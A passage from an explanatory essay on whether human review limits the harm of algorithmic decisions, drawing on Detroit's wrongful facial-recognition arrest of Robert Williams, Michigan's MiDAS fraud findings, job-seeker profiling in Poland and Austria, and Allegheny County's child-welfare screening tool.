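On 2 October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Five months later, a detective asked for a facial recognition search using stills from the security video. The cap hid part of the man's face, the light was bad and the resolution was low. Detroit's crime intelligence unit had access to facial recognition software but forwarded the request to the state police.

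Rank One's program listed an expired licence photo of Williams in ninth place but did not list his current one, which was in the same database. NEC's program listed no photo of him, and a separate search of an FBI system returned nothing. These results did not prove the match wrong, since different programs often produce different lists, but they were reason to doubt it, as were Coulson's notes. She rated the image "poor" and recorded that the shape of the head and face, the hairline, the ears and the jawline were obstructed or not visible. She also found several features consistent with Williams's photo, and sent the match to a supervisor, who approved it four minutes later.

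The report Detroit police received carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give them probable cause, the evidence they need for an arrest. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU's) *First Amended Complaint* (2023), the report left out Williams's similarity score and the other candidates, and Detroit police did not ask for either. The ACLU represented Williams, so the complaint gives his side of the case, but it also quotes Detroit officials publicly admitting many of the failures.

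Detective Donald Bussa took over the investigation in May 2019. A salesperson had talked to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its employees to appear in court, and Bussa never managed to show any of them a line-up. He turned instead to a security consultant who had only watched the video. On 30 July she compared six photos, including Williams's current licence photo, with a still she had brought, and picked Williams. A detective had already told her about the facial recognition match.

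Bussa then asked for an arrest warrant, citing a facial recognition "hit" and the consultant's choice. He did not mention that she had never seen the thief in person, that the probe image was blurry, or that the match was to an expired licence. A sergeant with no investigative experience signed the request. The county prosecutor's office and a magistrate approved it in August without receiving the video.

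Officers arrested Williams in his driveway on 9 January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face, and they realised he was not the man in the picture. One of them said, "I guess the computer got it wrong," according to Criminal Legal News. The prosecutor dropped the charge two weeks later.

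### Why eight people did not make eight checks

| Person | What they had to go on |
|---|---|
| State police analyst | The still and the lists of candidates |
| State police supervisor | The still and the analyst's choice |
| Detroit crime intelligence employee | The state's report, forwarded without a new comparison |
| Detective | The state's report and the video |
| Security consultant | The video, the still, six photos and the knowledge that there was a match |
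| Sergeant | The detective's written request |
| Prosecutor | The written request, without the video |
| Magistrate | The written request, without the video |

None of them had any evidence against Williams apart from his face. He was in the line-up because software had found a resemblance between his photo and the still. Anyone comparing the six photos with that still was therefore likely to choose him, guilty or not, whereas someone guessing would choose him only one time in six. This meant the line-up was not a separate test of the software's match. The ACLU of Michigan, in *Facial Recognition*, calls this kind of line-up "rigged". Even the salesperson would not have been a fully independent check, since a man who looks like the thief on camera may also look like the thief the salesperson remembers.

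Some invented figures illustrate how much independence matters. Suppose 10 out of 100 leads name the right person. Checking where each suspect's phone was at the time of the crime might keep 9 of the 10 right leads and eliminate 81 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the 18 remaining suspects would be guilty. A line-up based on the same resemblance that produced the lead might also keep 9 right leads but eliminate only 36 wrong ones. Only 9 of the 63 remaining suspects would then be guilty, or about 14%, slightly more than the 10% before the line-up.

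Bussa could have made checks that did not depend on appearance. Williams's lawyer told NPR, in a report carried by WGCU (2020), that the police never asked Williams for an alibi before arresting him. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft. Police also had a number plate linked to the suspected thief, and it had no connection with Williams.

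People eventually caught the mistake by comparing the picture with Williams himself. *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (Tarrant, 2023) lists Bussa's failure to interview Williams before the arrest among his departures from normal police practice. Tarrant was a former assistant police chief and a witness for Williams. An interview would have given the detectives the same chance to notice the error without jailing Williams.

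### Who took the blame

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, apologised in June 2020. He blamed "shoddy investigative work" but stood by the software, as Kelly (2020) reported in *‘Shoddy investigative work’*. The county prosecutor also apologised and said her office should not have brought the case based on the police investigation, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*. DataWorks Plus, which supplied the system that ran the two programs, told Vice (2020) that it did not tell customers how to use the system. Its general manager compared the technology to a shovel, which people can use to dig or as a weapon.

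Bussa was only partly a moral crumple zone, because he had real control over the case. He had months to investigate, could have dropped the lead, and had a written warning about its value as evidence. He also decided what to leave out of the warrant request. But according to the complaint, the department had not trained him as a detective, and it had no policy on facial recognition when his colleague requested the search. Michigan Public (2019) reported that officers had used the software for about a year and a half without a policy.

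Tarrant blames the department's policies, training and supervision as well as Bussa's decisions, and thinks the department failed to hold Bussa accountable. The chief's criticism directed attention away from the software, but Bussa seems to have learned little from it. He testified in 2022 that he still considered his actions appropriate.

The police argued that a match is only a lead and that officers may not arrest someone on a match alone. This rule is reasonable, and the state's report had stated it clearly. But the police could say they had followed it, because they also had a line-up. The rule required more evidence but did not require it to be independent of the match.

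Craig and his deputy, James White, also argued that a policy Detroit adopted in September 2019 would have prevented the arrest. The policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, and required two levels of review before a detective received a lead. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department says that it created a specific policy "following the incident". The policy came after the theft and the warrant, but it was almost four months old when officers arrested Williams. The department had not applied it to existing leads, so officers arrested him based on a search that department rules no longer allowed.

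Another of Bussa's cases had already given the department a reason to recheck old leads. On 31 July 2019, police arrested Michael Oliver on suspicion of snatching a phone. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* reports that the search had used a distorted still from the victim's video. After the match, police again held a photo line-up, run by an officer who knew which photo was the suspect's. Oliver had tattoos all over his arms, while the man in the video had none.

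A prosecutor noticed that Oliver was the wrong man and dropped the charges about two weeks after his arrest, but nobody used the discovery to look for other errors. Later that August, the county prosecutor's office approved the warrant request for Williams, which came from the same detective and relied on the same kind of evidence.

### The chief's 96%

Four days after he apologised, Craig told a public meeting that if police used only the software to identify people, "I would say 96 percent of the time it would misidentify," according to Vice. He added that relying on it alone would break department policy. The figure was his own estimate, and DataWorks Plus said it kept no statistics on accuracy in real use. A police captain, who like Craig wanted to keep the system, said detectives had found the match unhelpful in most of the 185 cases in which they had used it.

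A lead that is right one time in 25 could be valuable in a murder investigation if detectives can quickly rule out the other 24 people without arresting them. Craig also credited the software with helping police catch a suspect after a triple shooting in 2019. But he had just called the detectives' work shoddy, and such leads are useful only if detectives are good at ruling out the wrong ones.

His remarks are unusually good evidence of legitimisation, because he used the human check to defend a tool that he thought was nearly always wrong without it. They are also some evidence that review kept the tool in use, because any police chief could hardly justify arresting people on unchecked results that were wrong 96% of the time.

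Black people bore most of the risk of mistakes. Of the 70 searches between January and 22 June 2020, 68 used a picture of a Black person, and the police did not record a race for the other two. The digital rights group EFF puts the share at roughly 97% for 2023. The complaint also cites federal tests in which Rank One's programs misidentified Black people far more often than white people. Those tests used good photographs, so they do not show how large the difference would be with blurry stills.

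### Quick decisions in London

London's Metropolitan Police tested a different use of the technology, live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Officers have to decide quickly whether to stop someone. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed a series of these trials, and Green cites their work as evidence of high error rates in police algorithms.

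Officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible and rejected the other 16, which may have spared some innocent people a stop. They lost four of the 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14, nearly two-thirds, were the wrong people.

Time pressure could explain some of these mistakes, as Bainbridge would expect, but not what happened in Detroit, because Bussa had the lead for more than two months before the line-up. The London officers could check someone's identity on the street and let them go, so their mistakes usually did the person much less harm than an arrest would.

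### What the 2024 settlement changed

Williams sued the city in 2021. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News's *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and to change its procedures. The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024). Detroit did not admit liability, although its top lawyer had told the police board in 2020 that the city would.

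The table sets the failures in Williams's case against the rules that now apply. Some of the rules date from 2019.

| What happened to Williams | Present rule |
|---|---|
| Police searched with a blurry image in a shoplifting case | Examiners must reject unsuitable images, and may search only in cases of violent crime or first-degree home invasion |
| Detroit forwarded the lead without comparing the faces | Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead |
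| The warrant request did not mention the expired photo | A report attached to the request must give the photo's date and say how many others of the same person the database holds |
| The match was the only reason for the line-up | A supervisor must first confirm that there is independent, reliable evidence against the suspect |
| The consultant had seen only the video and knew about the match | Witnesses must have seen the suspect in person, and officers may not tell them about the match |
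| Bussa was in the room during the line-up | The officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect |
| A match and a line-up were enough for a warrant | Police need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve in writing |

The last rule addresses the main fault, because a line-up can no longer be the only confirmation of a match. The rule on approving leads is weaker because it does not prevent the second examiner from knowing which candidate the first one chose, so the second may repeat the first one's mistake.

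The department also had to train its detectives, including on the technology's lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Within 180 days, it had to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If an arrest had no independent evidence behind it, the department had to tell the prosecutor. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the police may not propose weakening the new protections.

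This is much closer to Green's institutional oversight than a rule requiring someone to look at the match would be. But the auditors had to look for independent evidence behind each arrest, not measure how often the software had suggested the wrong person. The department must include the number of searches and leads in its weekly reports to the police board, and the number of investigations the technology assisted in its annual report. It doesn't have to include the number of wrong leads in either. Detroit could therefore follow all these rules and still have no measured figure to replace Craig's estimate.

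### Better software, stricter procedure or bans

The settlement did not require Detroit to use different software, and its new forms still name DataWorks Plus. The state police did change one of their two programs. By January 2023, according to Coulson's deposition, they had replaced NEC's program, which had not listed Williams, with one from Cognitech. They kept Rank One's, which had listed him. One search is too little evidence to show that they made the wrong choice, but nothing about the change suggests that the arrest led them to choose a more accurate program.

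Under Green's rule, an agency would have to improve an unreliable algorithm or stop using it. Here, better software could have solved only part of the problem, because no program can find a culprit whose photo is not in the database. A match threshold might have helped, since the software might then have returned no candidates for an image as poor as Shinola's, but police would also have lost some correct leads. The settlement does not require a threshold.

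Most of the changes in Detroit were procedural, and much of the change followed public pressure. The complaint says the department wrote its first rules in April 2019, after people learned that its use of the software was unregulated. That summer, the police board postponed a vote on a fuller policy because of a public backlash, and the stricter policy followed in September. That policy did not prevent another wrongful arrest in 2023, when police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was pregnant, for a carjacking. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* reports that the department changed its rules on line-ups and facial recognition after her arrest. Williams's lawsuit then put the new rules under court supervision. None of these accounts attributes a reform to officers rejecting bad matches.

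Detroit's rules do not bind police elsewhere. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who is not related to Robert, for indecent exposure after a facial recognition search and a photo line-up. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. News organisations reported in March 2026 that Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, had spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition in a bank fraud case. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. In both cases, checking basic facts other than the suspect's face could have prevented the arrest.

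By February 2023, at least 20 other American jurisdictions had barred their police from using facial recognition, according to the complaint, including San Francisco, Boston, Minneapolis and the state of Vermont. San Francisco acted in May 2019, before Williams's arrest, so his case cannot explain the first bans. Boston's council voted for its ban in June 2020, the same week his story became public. The councillor who proposed the ban cited racial bias and a chilling effect on civil liberties, and the city's police commissioner did not oppose it.

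Better procedures only partly address the first objection and do not address the second. Washington State lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if important decisions receive "meaningful human review", but King County, which includes Seattle, has banned it. Robert Williams welcomed Detroit's new safeguards but told reporters that he would prefer the police not to use the technology at all.

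## Benefit and employment offices in Michigan and Poland

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency often found people responsible for fraud without anyone looking at their files. The agency later reviewed both these automatic findings and others that had involved its staff, which allows a rough comparison. In Poland's job centres, an adviser sat with every job seeker from 2014 to 2019 and could change the algorithm's result, but advisers almost never did.

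### How a mismatch became fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, searched unemployment claims for discrepancies, mainly between what claimants and their employers had reported. Five claimants sued over it. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in their case, Judge David Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It ran on "logic trees", fixed chains of rules that the agency supplied and a software company, FAST Enterprises, turned into code. In a fully automatic case, it worked like this:

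1. The program flagged a discrepancy, such as wages for a period in which the person had claimed benefits.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.
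4. It issued notices demanding the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it began collection, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

Fraud requires intent, and the program could not assess it. Failure to answer the questionnaire was poor evidence of intent, because the questionnaire often arrived long after the person had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo drew benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014, an examiner opened a fraud case because her former employer said she had quit, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not answer. A year later the agency charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

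Other claimants had done nothing wrong. Gerdes (2016), in *“Robo-Fraud” Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, reproduces a memo that Luke Shaefer and Steve Gray of the University of Michigan sent to the US Department of Labor in May 2015. They describe a nursing assistant whose employer laid her off when she was pregnant and encouraged her to claim unemployment benefits. The employer hoped to rehire her, so it recorded the layoff as a leave of absence. Three months after her benefits ended, she received a notice that she owed more than $20,000.

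Shaefer and Gray calculated that in 2014 the agency established more than five times its usual number of fraud cases, although new claims for benefits had fallen to a forty-year low. They also noted that a 2011 law let the agency keep part of what it collected. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the state fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. In the earlier calculation of when an agency will pay for a repair, each error costs the agency money, but in Michigan a false fraud finding that nobody appealed could bring money in.

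### The people already in the process

Staff could do any step themselves except generating the questionnaire. But to decide whether a claimant had committed fraud, they used the same logic trees as the program, and the trees required them to find fraud if the claimant had not replied. An examiner who applied the trees correctly would reach the same answer as the program, but more slowly.

It was not always clear afterwards whether a person had decided a case. The word "batch" beside a stage in the file meant that MiDAS had completed that stage automatically. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another of the five claimants. Lawson found this curious, because "batch" appeared beside each change of stage, and the changes happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

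The agency could have chosen a more conventional arrangement suggested by CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm that helped plan the system. MiDAS would only have recommended decisions, and an examiner would have reviewed them. But an examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too punitive. The proposal would have satisfied many human-in-the-loop mandates, but it would have made agreement the easy choice for examiners with full caseloads.

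Some employees had doubts but no power to act on them. In another Cahoo ruling, in 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the testimony of Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit. He said he had recommended against the decision trees for fraud and his advice "went unheeded". The manager who collected overpayments said she could not stop a collection. When claimants called to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and phone customer service.

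### Ninety-three per cent, or eighty-five

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published results during its reviews, and the best-known figure is an early one. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency had overturned 93% of the 22,427 cases it had reviewed. The final count is in the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Fraud findings | Date of result | Reviewed | Reversed |
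|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first batch | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Automatic, all | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| With staff involvement, first batch | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, all | August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

If the final total includes the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 75% of the remaining automatic findings, so 93% somewhat overstates the overall reversal rate. At the overall rate of 85%, the agency still withdrew more than 34,000 automatic fraud accusations.

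The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also withdrew nearly 10,000 accusations that an investigator had handled, which is a bad record for human involvement. The share withdrawn was 41 percentage points lower than for accusations the program handled alone, but this does not show that investigators prevented about half of the errors, because the agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the investigators' cases as ones that had later involved both staff and contact with the claimant. Claimants the agency had reached could explain what had happened or admit to fraud, whereas many people in the other group had probably never seen the questionnaire. This contact may have mattered more than anything an investigator decided. The agency may also have referred the cases with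 the strongest evidence to investigators.

The reviews covered only people whom the agency had accused, leaving out anyone an investigator had cleared at the start. Michigan's figure could therefore result whether investigators caught most of the program's errors or none. Suppose, with invented figures, that the program flags 1,000 people, of whom 850 did not commit fraud. Investigators clear 732 of the 850 and nobody else. They have caught 86% of the errors, but 118 of the remaining 268 accusations, or 44%, are false. If 440 of the 1,000 flags were false and investigators cleared nobody, 44% of the accusations would also be false.

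The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. A reversal therefore does not mean that the claimant was owed the money. The program had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly attributed it to fraud, and the fraud finding led to the penalty.

### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan agency's interim report on cases with staff involvement, attributes 72% of the reversals, nearly 5,000 cases, to averaging wages over a quarter.

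Employers typically report wages by quarter, but people claim unemployment benefits by the week. Suppose a worker earns $6,500 in the first seven weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other six. The wages average $500 a week over the 13-week quarter, so the worker appears to have earned and hidden $500 in each week of unemployment. CSG had recommended spreading income this way if the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using this method to show that somebody had worked in a given week.

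Shaefer and Gray describe an electrician, Kevin Grifka, who lost $9,000 in tax refunds to the agency after it made this mistake. They say that a human reviewing his file would have spotted it. A careful reviewer might have, but people had taken part in all of the nearly 5,000 cases and the mistake had still gone uncorrected. Averaging was the agency's policy, so an employee who noticed the problem would have had to reject the policy as well as the output.

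Reviewers had a better chance of catching some of the other errors. In 15% of the reversals, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, it already had the new information, which had arrived after the original decision. An investigator with more time, or permission to wait a few weeks, could have avoided many of these errors.

Australia made the same mistake on a larger scale in its Robodebt scheme. From 2016, its welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with yearly totals from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the agency could spread the yearly total evenly over the fortnights and demand repayment of benefits. In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's agreement, declared one woman's debt invalid. Her entitlement depended on what she had earned in each fortnight, which an average could not show.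 Even if officials had checked the arithmetic for every debt, they would have had no lawful basis for demanding repayment on that basis alone. They could have obtained payslips for each fortnight, which would have made the average unnecessary.

### What ended the automatic findings

Michigan's agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. According to the 2021 ruling, its director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, ordered this because staff had alerted her that the system was finding fraud too often. This is some evidence against Green, since employees noticed a fault and management acted on it. However, the employees warned her about a pattern rather than rejecting individual outputs.

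Outsiders were already pressing the agency. Claimants, the United Auto Workers and the Sugar Law Center, a Detroit legal charity, had sued in April, and Shaefer and Gray had written to Washington in May. When a federal official told Moffet-Massey in September that an automated system may not decide that someone committed fraud, she replied that her staff had combed through the rules and found no such limit. The Department of Labor formally ruled against the agency in November. Staff had probably given warnings before 2015 too, as Geskey says he did, so outside pressure may explain why the 2015 warning succeeded.

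Michigan then required human review by law. MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* dates the bill to October 2015, two months after the shut-off. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* (1936), as later amended, forbids a fraud finding "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and "independently determine" that the violation was intentional.

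The law is more specific than most mandates. An examiner who merely follows the program's logic tree has not made an independent decision, and the law names intent, the question the program could not answer. It does not specify how long the examination should take or what evidence is enough. In May 2016, before the law passed, Michigan Public (2016) reported doubts about the state's claim that people were reviewing the flags. John Philo of the Sugar Law Center said the agency was still deciding fraud cases automatically.

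The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency improved its procedures as it introduced human reviewers. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists the terms on which it settled the federal lawsuit. The agency would ensure that employers' wage records let it assign earnings to a particular week, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection during an appeal. Weekly wage records remove the need to average earnings. The agency said it had been doing most of this since 2015, so introducing human review did not stop it from repairing the process, contrary to what the theory of entrenchment would predict.

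The computer system itself lasted much longer. In the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024), a later director, Julia Dale, said the system did not meet users' needs and that a replacement should be fully functional in 2025. Human review may have made the old system tolerable in the meantime, but the cost of MiDAS, which FOX 17 put at $47 million, is a simpler explanation for its continued use.

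### Repayment and blame

By December 2016, the agency was refunding $5.4 million to 2,571 people, and by August 2017 the total had risen to more than $20.8 million. The refunds were much less than the agency had demanded, partly because it had never collected many of the penalties.

A separate class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought compensation. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court reduced the number of people who could receive it, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General (2022). MIRS News reports that in July 2022 the same court held that people falsely accused between 2013 and 2015 could seek money from the state. The parties announced a $20 million settlement that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, more than eight years after the agency stopped the practice. The claimants' lawyers, Pitt, McGehee, Palmer, Bonanni & Rivers,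 say in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that more than 3,000 people will share the settlement. The average is less than $7,000 each.

Most of the findings had no reviewer behind them, so there was no obvious person to take the blame as a moral crumple zone. Blame shifted towards the people who had built and run the system. The five claimants in the Cahoo case sued the agency's managers and its contractors. FAST and CSG replied that the agency alone had controlled the logic trees, but Lawson let the claims against them continue because both had worked closely with the agency on the system. In June 2023 a federal appeals court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that the managers Moffet-Massey and Geskey were immune, since no earlier case had clearly established that such notices and appeal procedures were inadequate. The court did not decide whether the notices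 were constitutional.

### Three profiles in Poland

Poland used an algorithm to ration help for the unemployed. A 2014 reform required job centres to sort everyone who registered into one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of assistance they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, an adviser interviewed each person at a computer, and each entry received a score from 0 to 8. The total determined the person's profile.

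Although the interview looked like a conversation, the adviser had to choose from fixed answers, including one of 22 for the main obstacle to finding work. About 2% of people were assigned to the first profile, 65% to the second and 33% to the third. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that officials classified the third group as lacking "employment potential" and formally excluded them from most back-to-work programmes. Job seekers could not appeal, and the government had not published the scoring rules, so anyone who suspected a mistake could do little except try to persuade the adviser.

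Advisers could change a profile, but reportedly did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Even if every change was right, the changes could have corrected only a small share of the errors unless the algorithm made very few. If it had put 10% of people in the wrong profile, for example, changing 1% of the profiles would have corrected at most a tenth of the mistakes.

The advisers may have had more influence than this suggests. They conducted the interviews and entered the answers, so an adviser who thought a job seeker belonged in the second profile could have picked a different obstacle from the list of 22. The system would then have produced the profile the adviser wanted, and nobody would have recorded a change. This would have helped the job seeker but hidden the fault from anyone trying to improve the scores.

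Researchers usually explain rare overrides by automation bias. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish job centres, argues that this explanation neglects the setting, and groups the influences on advisers under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Advisers left profiles unchanged partly because of ordinary working conditions. They had heavy caseloads, and questioning a profile took longer than accepting it. They had little training in how the tool worked, and because the scoring rules were secret, they could not trace a strange result to its cause. The rules on when a change was justified were unclear, and some managers discouraged changes altogether.

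Even without automation bias, an adviser who was sure that a profile was wrong might leave it unchanged, knowing that the manager would object. The recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment on discrimination also lacked a reason to resist the algorithm. Advisers would need clear grounds for a change, time to write them down and a manager who did not treat every change as a problem. Michigan's consultants had proposed nearly the opposite, requiring a manager's approval for each disagreement with the system.

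### What ended profiling

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog forced the government to plan to end profiling by December 2019. The Constitutional Tribunal seems to have been decisive, because the government could ignore the other critics but not a binding judgment. In 2018, in a case brought by the Commissioner for Human Rights, the tribunal held that parliament had to specify in a statute which personal data job centres would collect for profiling. The existing law had left the labour ministry to decide this by regulation. Poland's Supreme Audit Office had also criticised profiling as ineffective, so the government had little reason to pass a new law to keep it.

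The tribunal's objection did not concern how many people the algorithm misplaced. As with Robodebt, advisers could not have fixed the flaw by handling individual cases better. The record of overrides probably didn't help much either, because it contained so little that an analyst could hardly have used it to find which questions or scores were causing mistakes. At most, critics could cite the low number of overrides as a sign that advisers had little power in practice to change the algorithm's decisions.

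It is harder to say whether that power prolonged profiling. The system lasted about five years, and for most of that time it had advisers who rarely corrected it. But officials had other reasons to keep it, such as saving money on people they thought unlikely to find work, and nobody can know how long they would have kept it without the advisers.

### Austria's "second opinion"

Austria's employment service developed an algorithm that also divided job seekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. It counted being a woman as a disadvantage, which the service defended as a description of the labour market. The service also argued that the output was only a "second opinion" for advisers. Green criticised this second defence, which became important in court.

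In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the service from using the algorithm from the start of 2021, when the service had planned to introduce it nationwide. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban that December on the grounds that advisers would make the final decision. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside so that the lower court could establish how far the algorithm's result would determine what advisers did in practice, since under EU law a formal right to decide might not be enough.

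Poland's employment advisers had the right to override the algorithm, and used it in fewer than one case in a hundred. A similar count from Austria would have been useful evidence, but Austria's employment service had never put its algorithm into regular nationwide use, so the judges had little record of advisers' past behavior when considering how they would use it.

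## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

For about 17 months, a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, caused a program that rates reports of child neglect to show call workers the wrong score for some families. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. This is the best evidence from a working agency that reviewers can limit the damage an algorithm does. Austria's judges had little comparable evidence of what advisers would do with a bad score.

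### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. These make up about four-fifths of the total, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). Until August 2016, call workers made this choice without an assessment tool. They could look up a family's records, but there were too many to read for every call. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) condenses those records into a single number.

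Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the first version worked:

1. A call worker took the report, gathered information about the family and recommended whether to investigate.
2. The worker then ran the tool, which drew on county records of earlier reports, crime, mental-health treatment and public benefits.
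3. One model estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if it did. The program converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20.
4. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.
5. A supervisor read the report, saw the score and made the final decision.

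A foster-care score of 18 or more triggered a flag called "mandatory screen-in". A supervisor could still decide not to investigate, but had to document the reason. Supervisors overrode the flag for 21% of flagged children.

Call workers made a recommendation before they saw the score, roughly the order that Agudo and colleagues proposed after their experiments. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county also does not show the score to the investigators who later visit the family. The score can lead to an investigation but cannot directly influence the investigator's conclusions.

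### The wrong scores

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova explain that some of the program's database queries returned zero when they should have returned a count or a "yes". A family with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close to correct.

The researchers recalculated each score from the correct records and compared it with the score the worker saw. Their data covered 11,802 reports in which the worker had a choice. If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct. The figures for displayed scores of 11 to 15 show that they did not.

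| Displayed score of 11 to 15 | Reports that workers chose to investigate | Investigations that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score was higher | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct score was the same or lower | About 30% | 15% |

The last column suggests that the extra investigations were worthwhile. This evidence is fairly good because the investigators, unlike Wisconsin's supervising officers, had not seen the score.

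Among children who should have had a flag, workers also investigated at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports flagged by mistake, but also about 34% of all flagged reports. By the break-even rule, overrides at these rates would reduce the number of errors only if more than about 44% of flags were false. This test is too harsh here because it treats the corrected score as the right answer. A family with a correctly calculated high score can still be the subject of a trivial complaint.

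Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) were more cautious about the flags in a longer analysis with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Only 41 reports were falsely flagged. Workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar reports without a flag, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This hints at automation bias where disagreeing required a supervisor's approval, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. The earlier finding can still be true, since workers may be less likely to investigate after a false flag than after a correct one, but more likely than after no flag.

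The evidence that review helped is therefore much stronger for children the tool had rated too low than for families it had rated too high. Unnecessary investigations also matter because, according to the tool's own documentation, investigations can harm families.

### What the workers could see

Call workers had heard the allegation themselves, and they could open the county's records, which still contained the correct history when the tool had counted it as zero. They also had some time to look, and many knew how to read the records without the tool because they had learned the job before it arrived.

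The call workers had information of their own, so they did not face the impossible task Bainbridge described. They were in a much better position than the reviewers in most of the laboratory studies, who had only the facts the algorithm had used and overrode it badly. Their position also differed from that of the security consultant in Detroit, who had little to compare except one face with another.

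It is less clear that workers noticed the scores were wrong and corrected for it. Fogliato and colleagues found that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with scores that were too low led to services more often than other reports with the same corrected score, so they seem to have been riskier in ways that even a working tool would have missed. Workers may have been responding to something alarming in the call. Their decisions had also tracked the corrected scores quite closely even before the tool existed.

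*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) supports this reading with transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision.

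Allegheny's workers did take some account of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that qualified for a flag, up from 58%, and fewer of those with low or moderate scores. When a worker overrode a wrong score, the effect on the child was the same whether the worker had spotted a mistake or formed an independent opinion, but only a worker who had spotted the mistake could report it.

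The advantage may also fade. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, since they would never have screened calls without a score. By 2024 the county was planning training for new staff, but the training was to cover the science and use of the tool.

### Did review narrow the racial gap?

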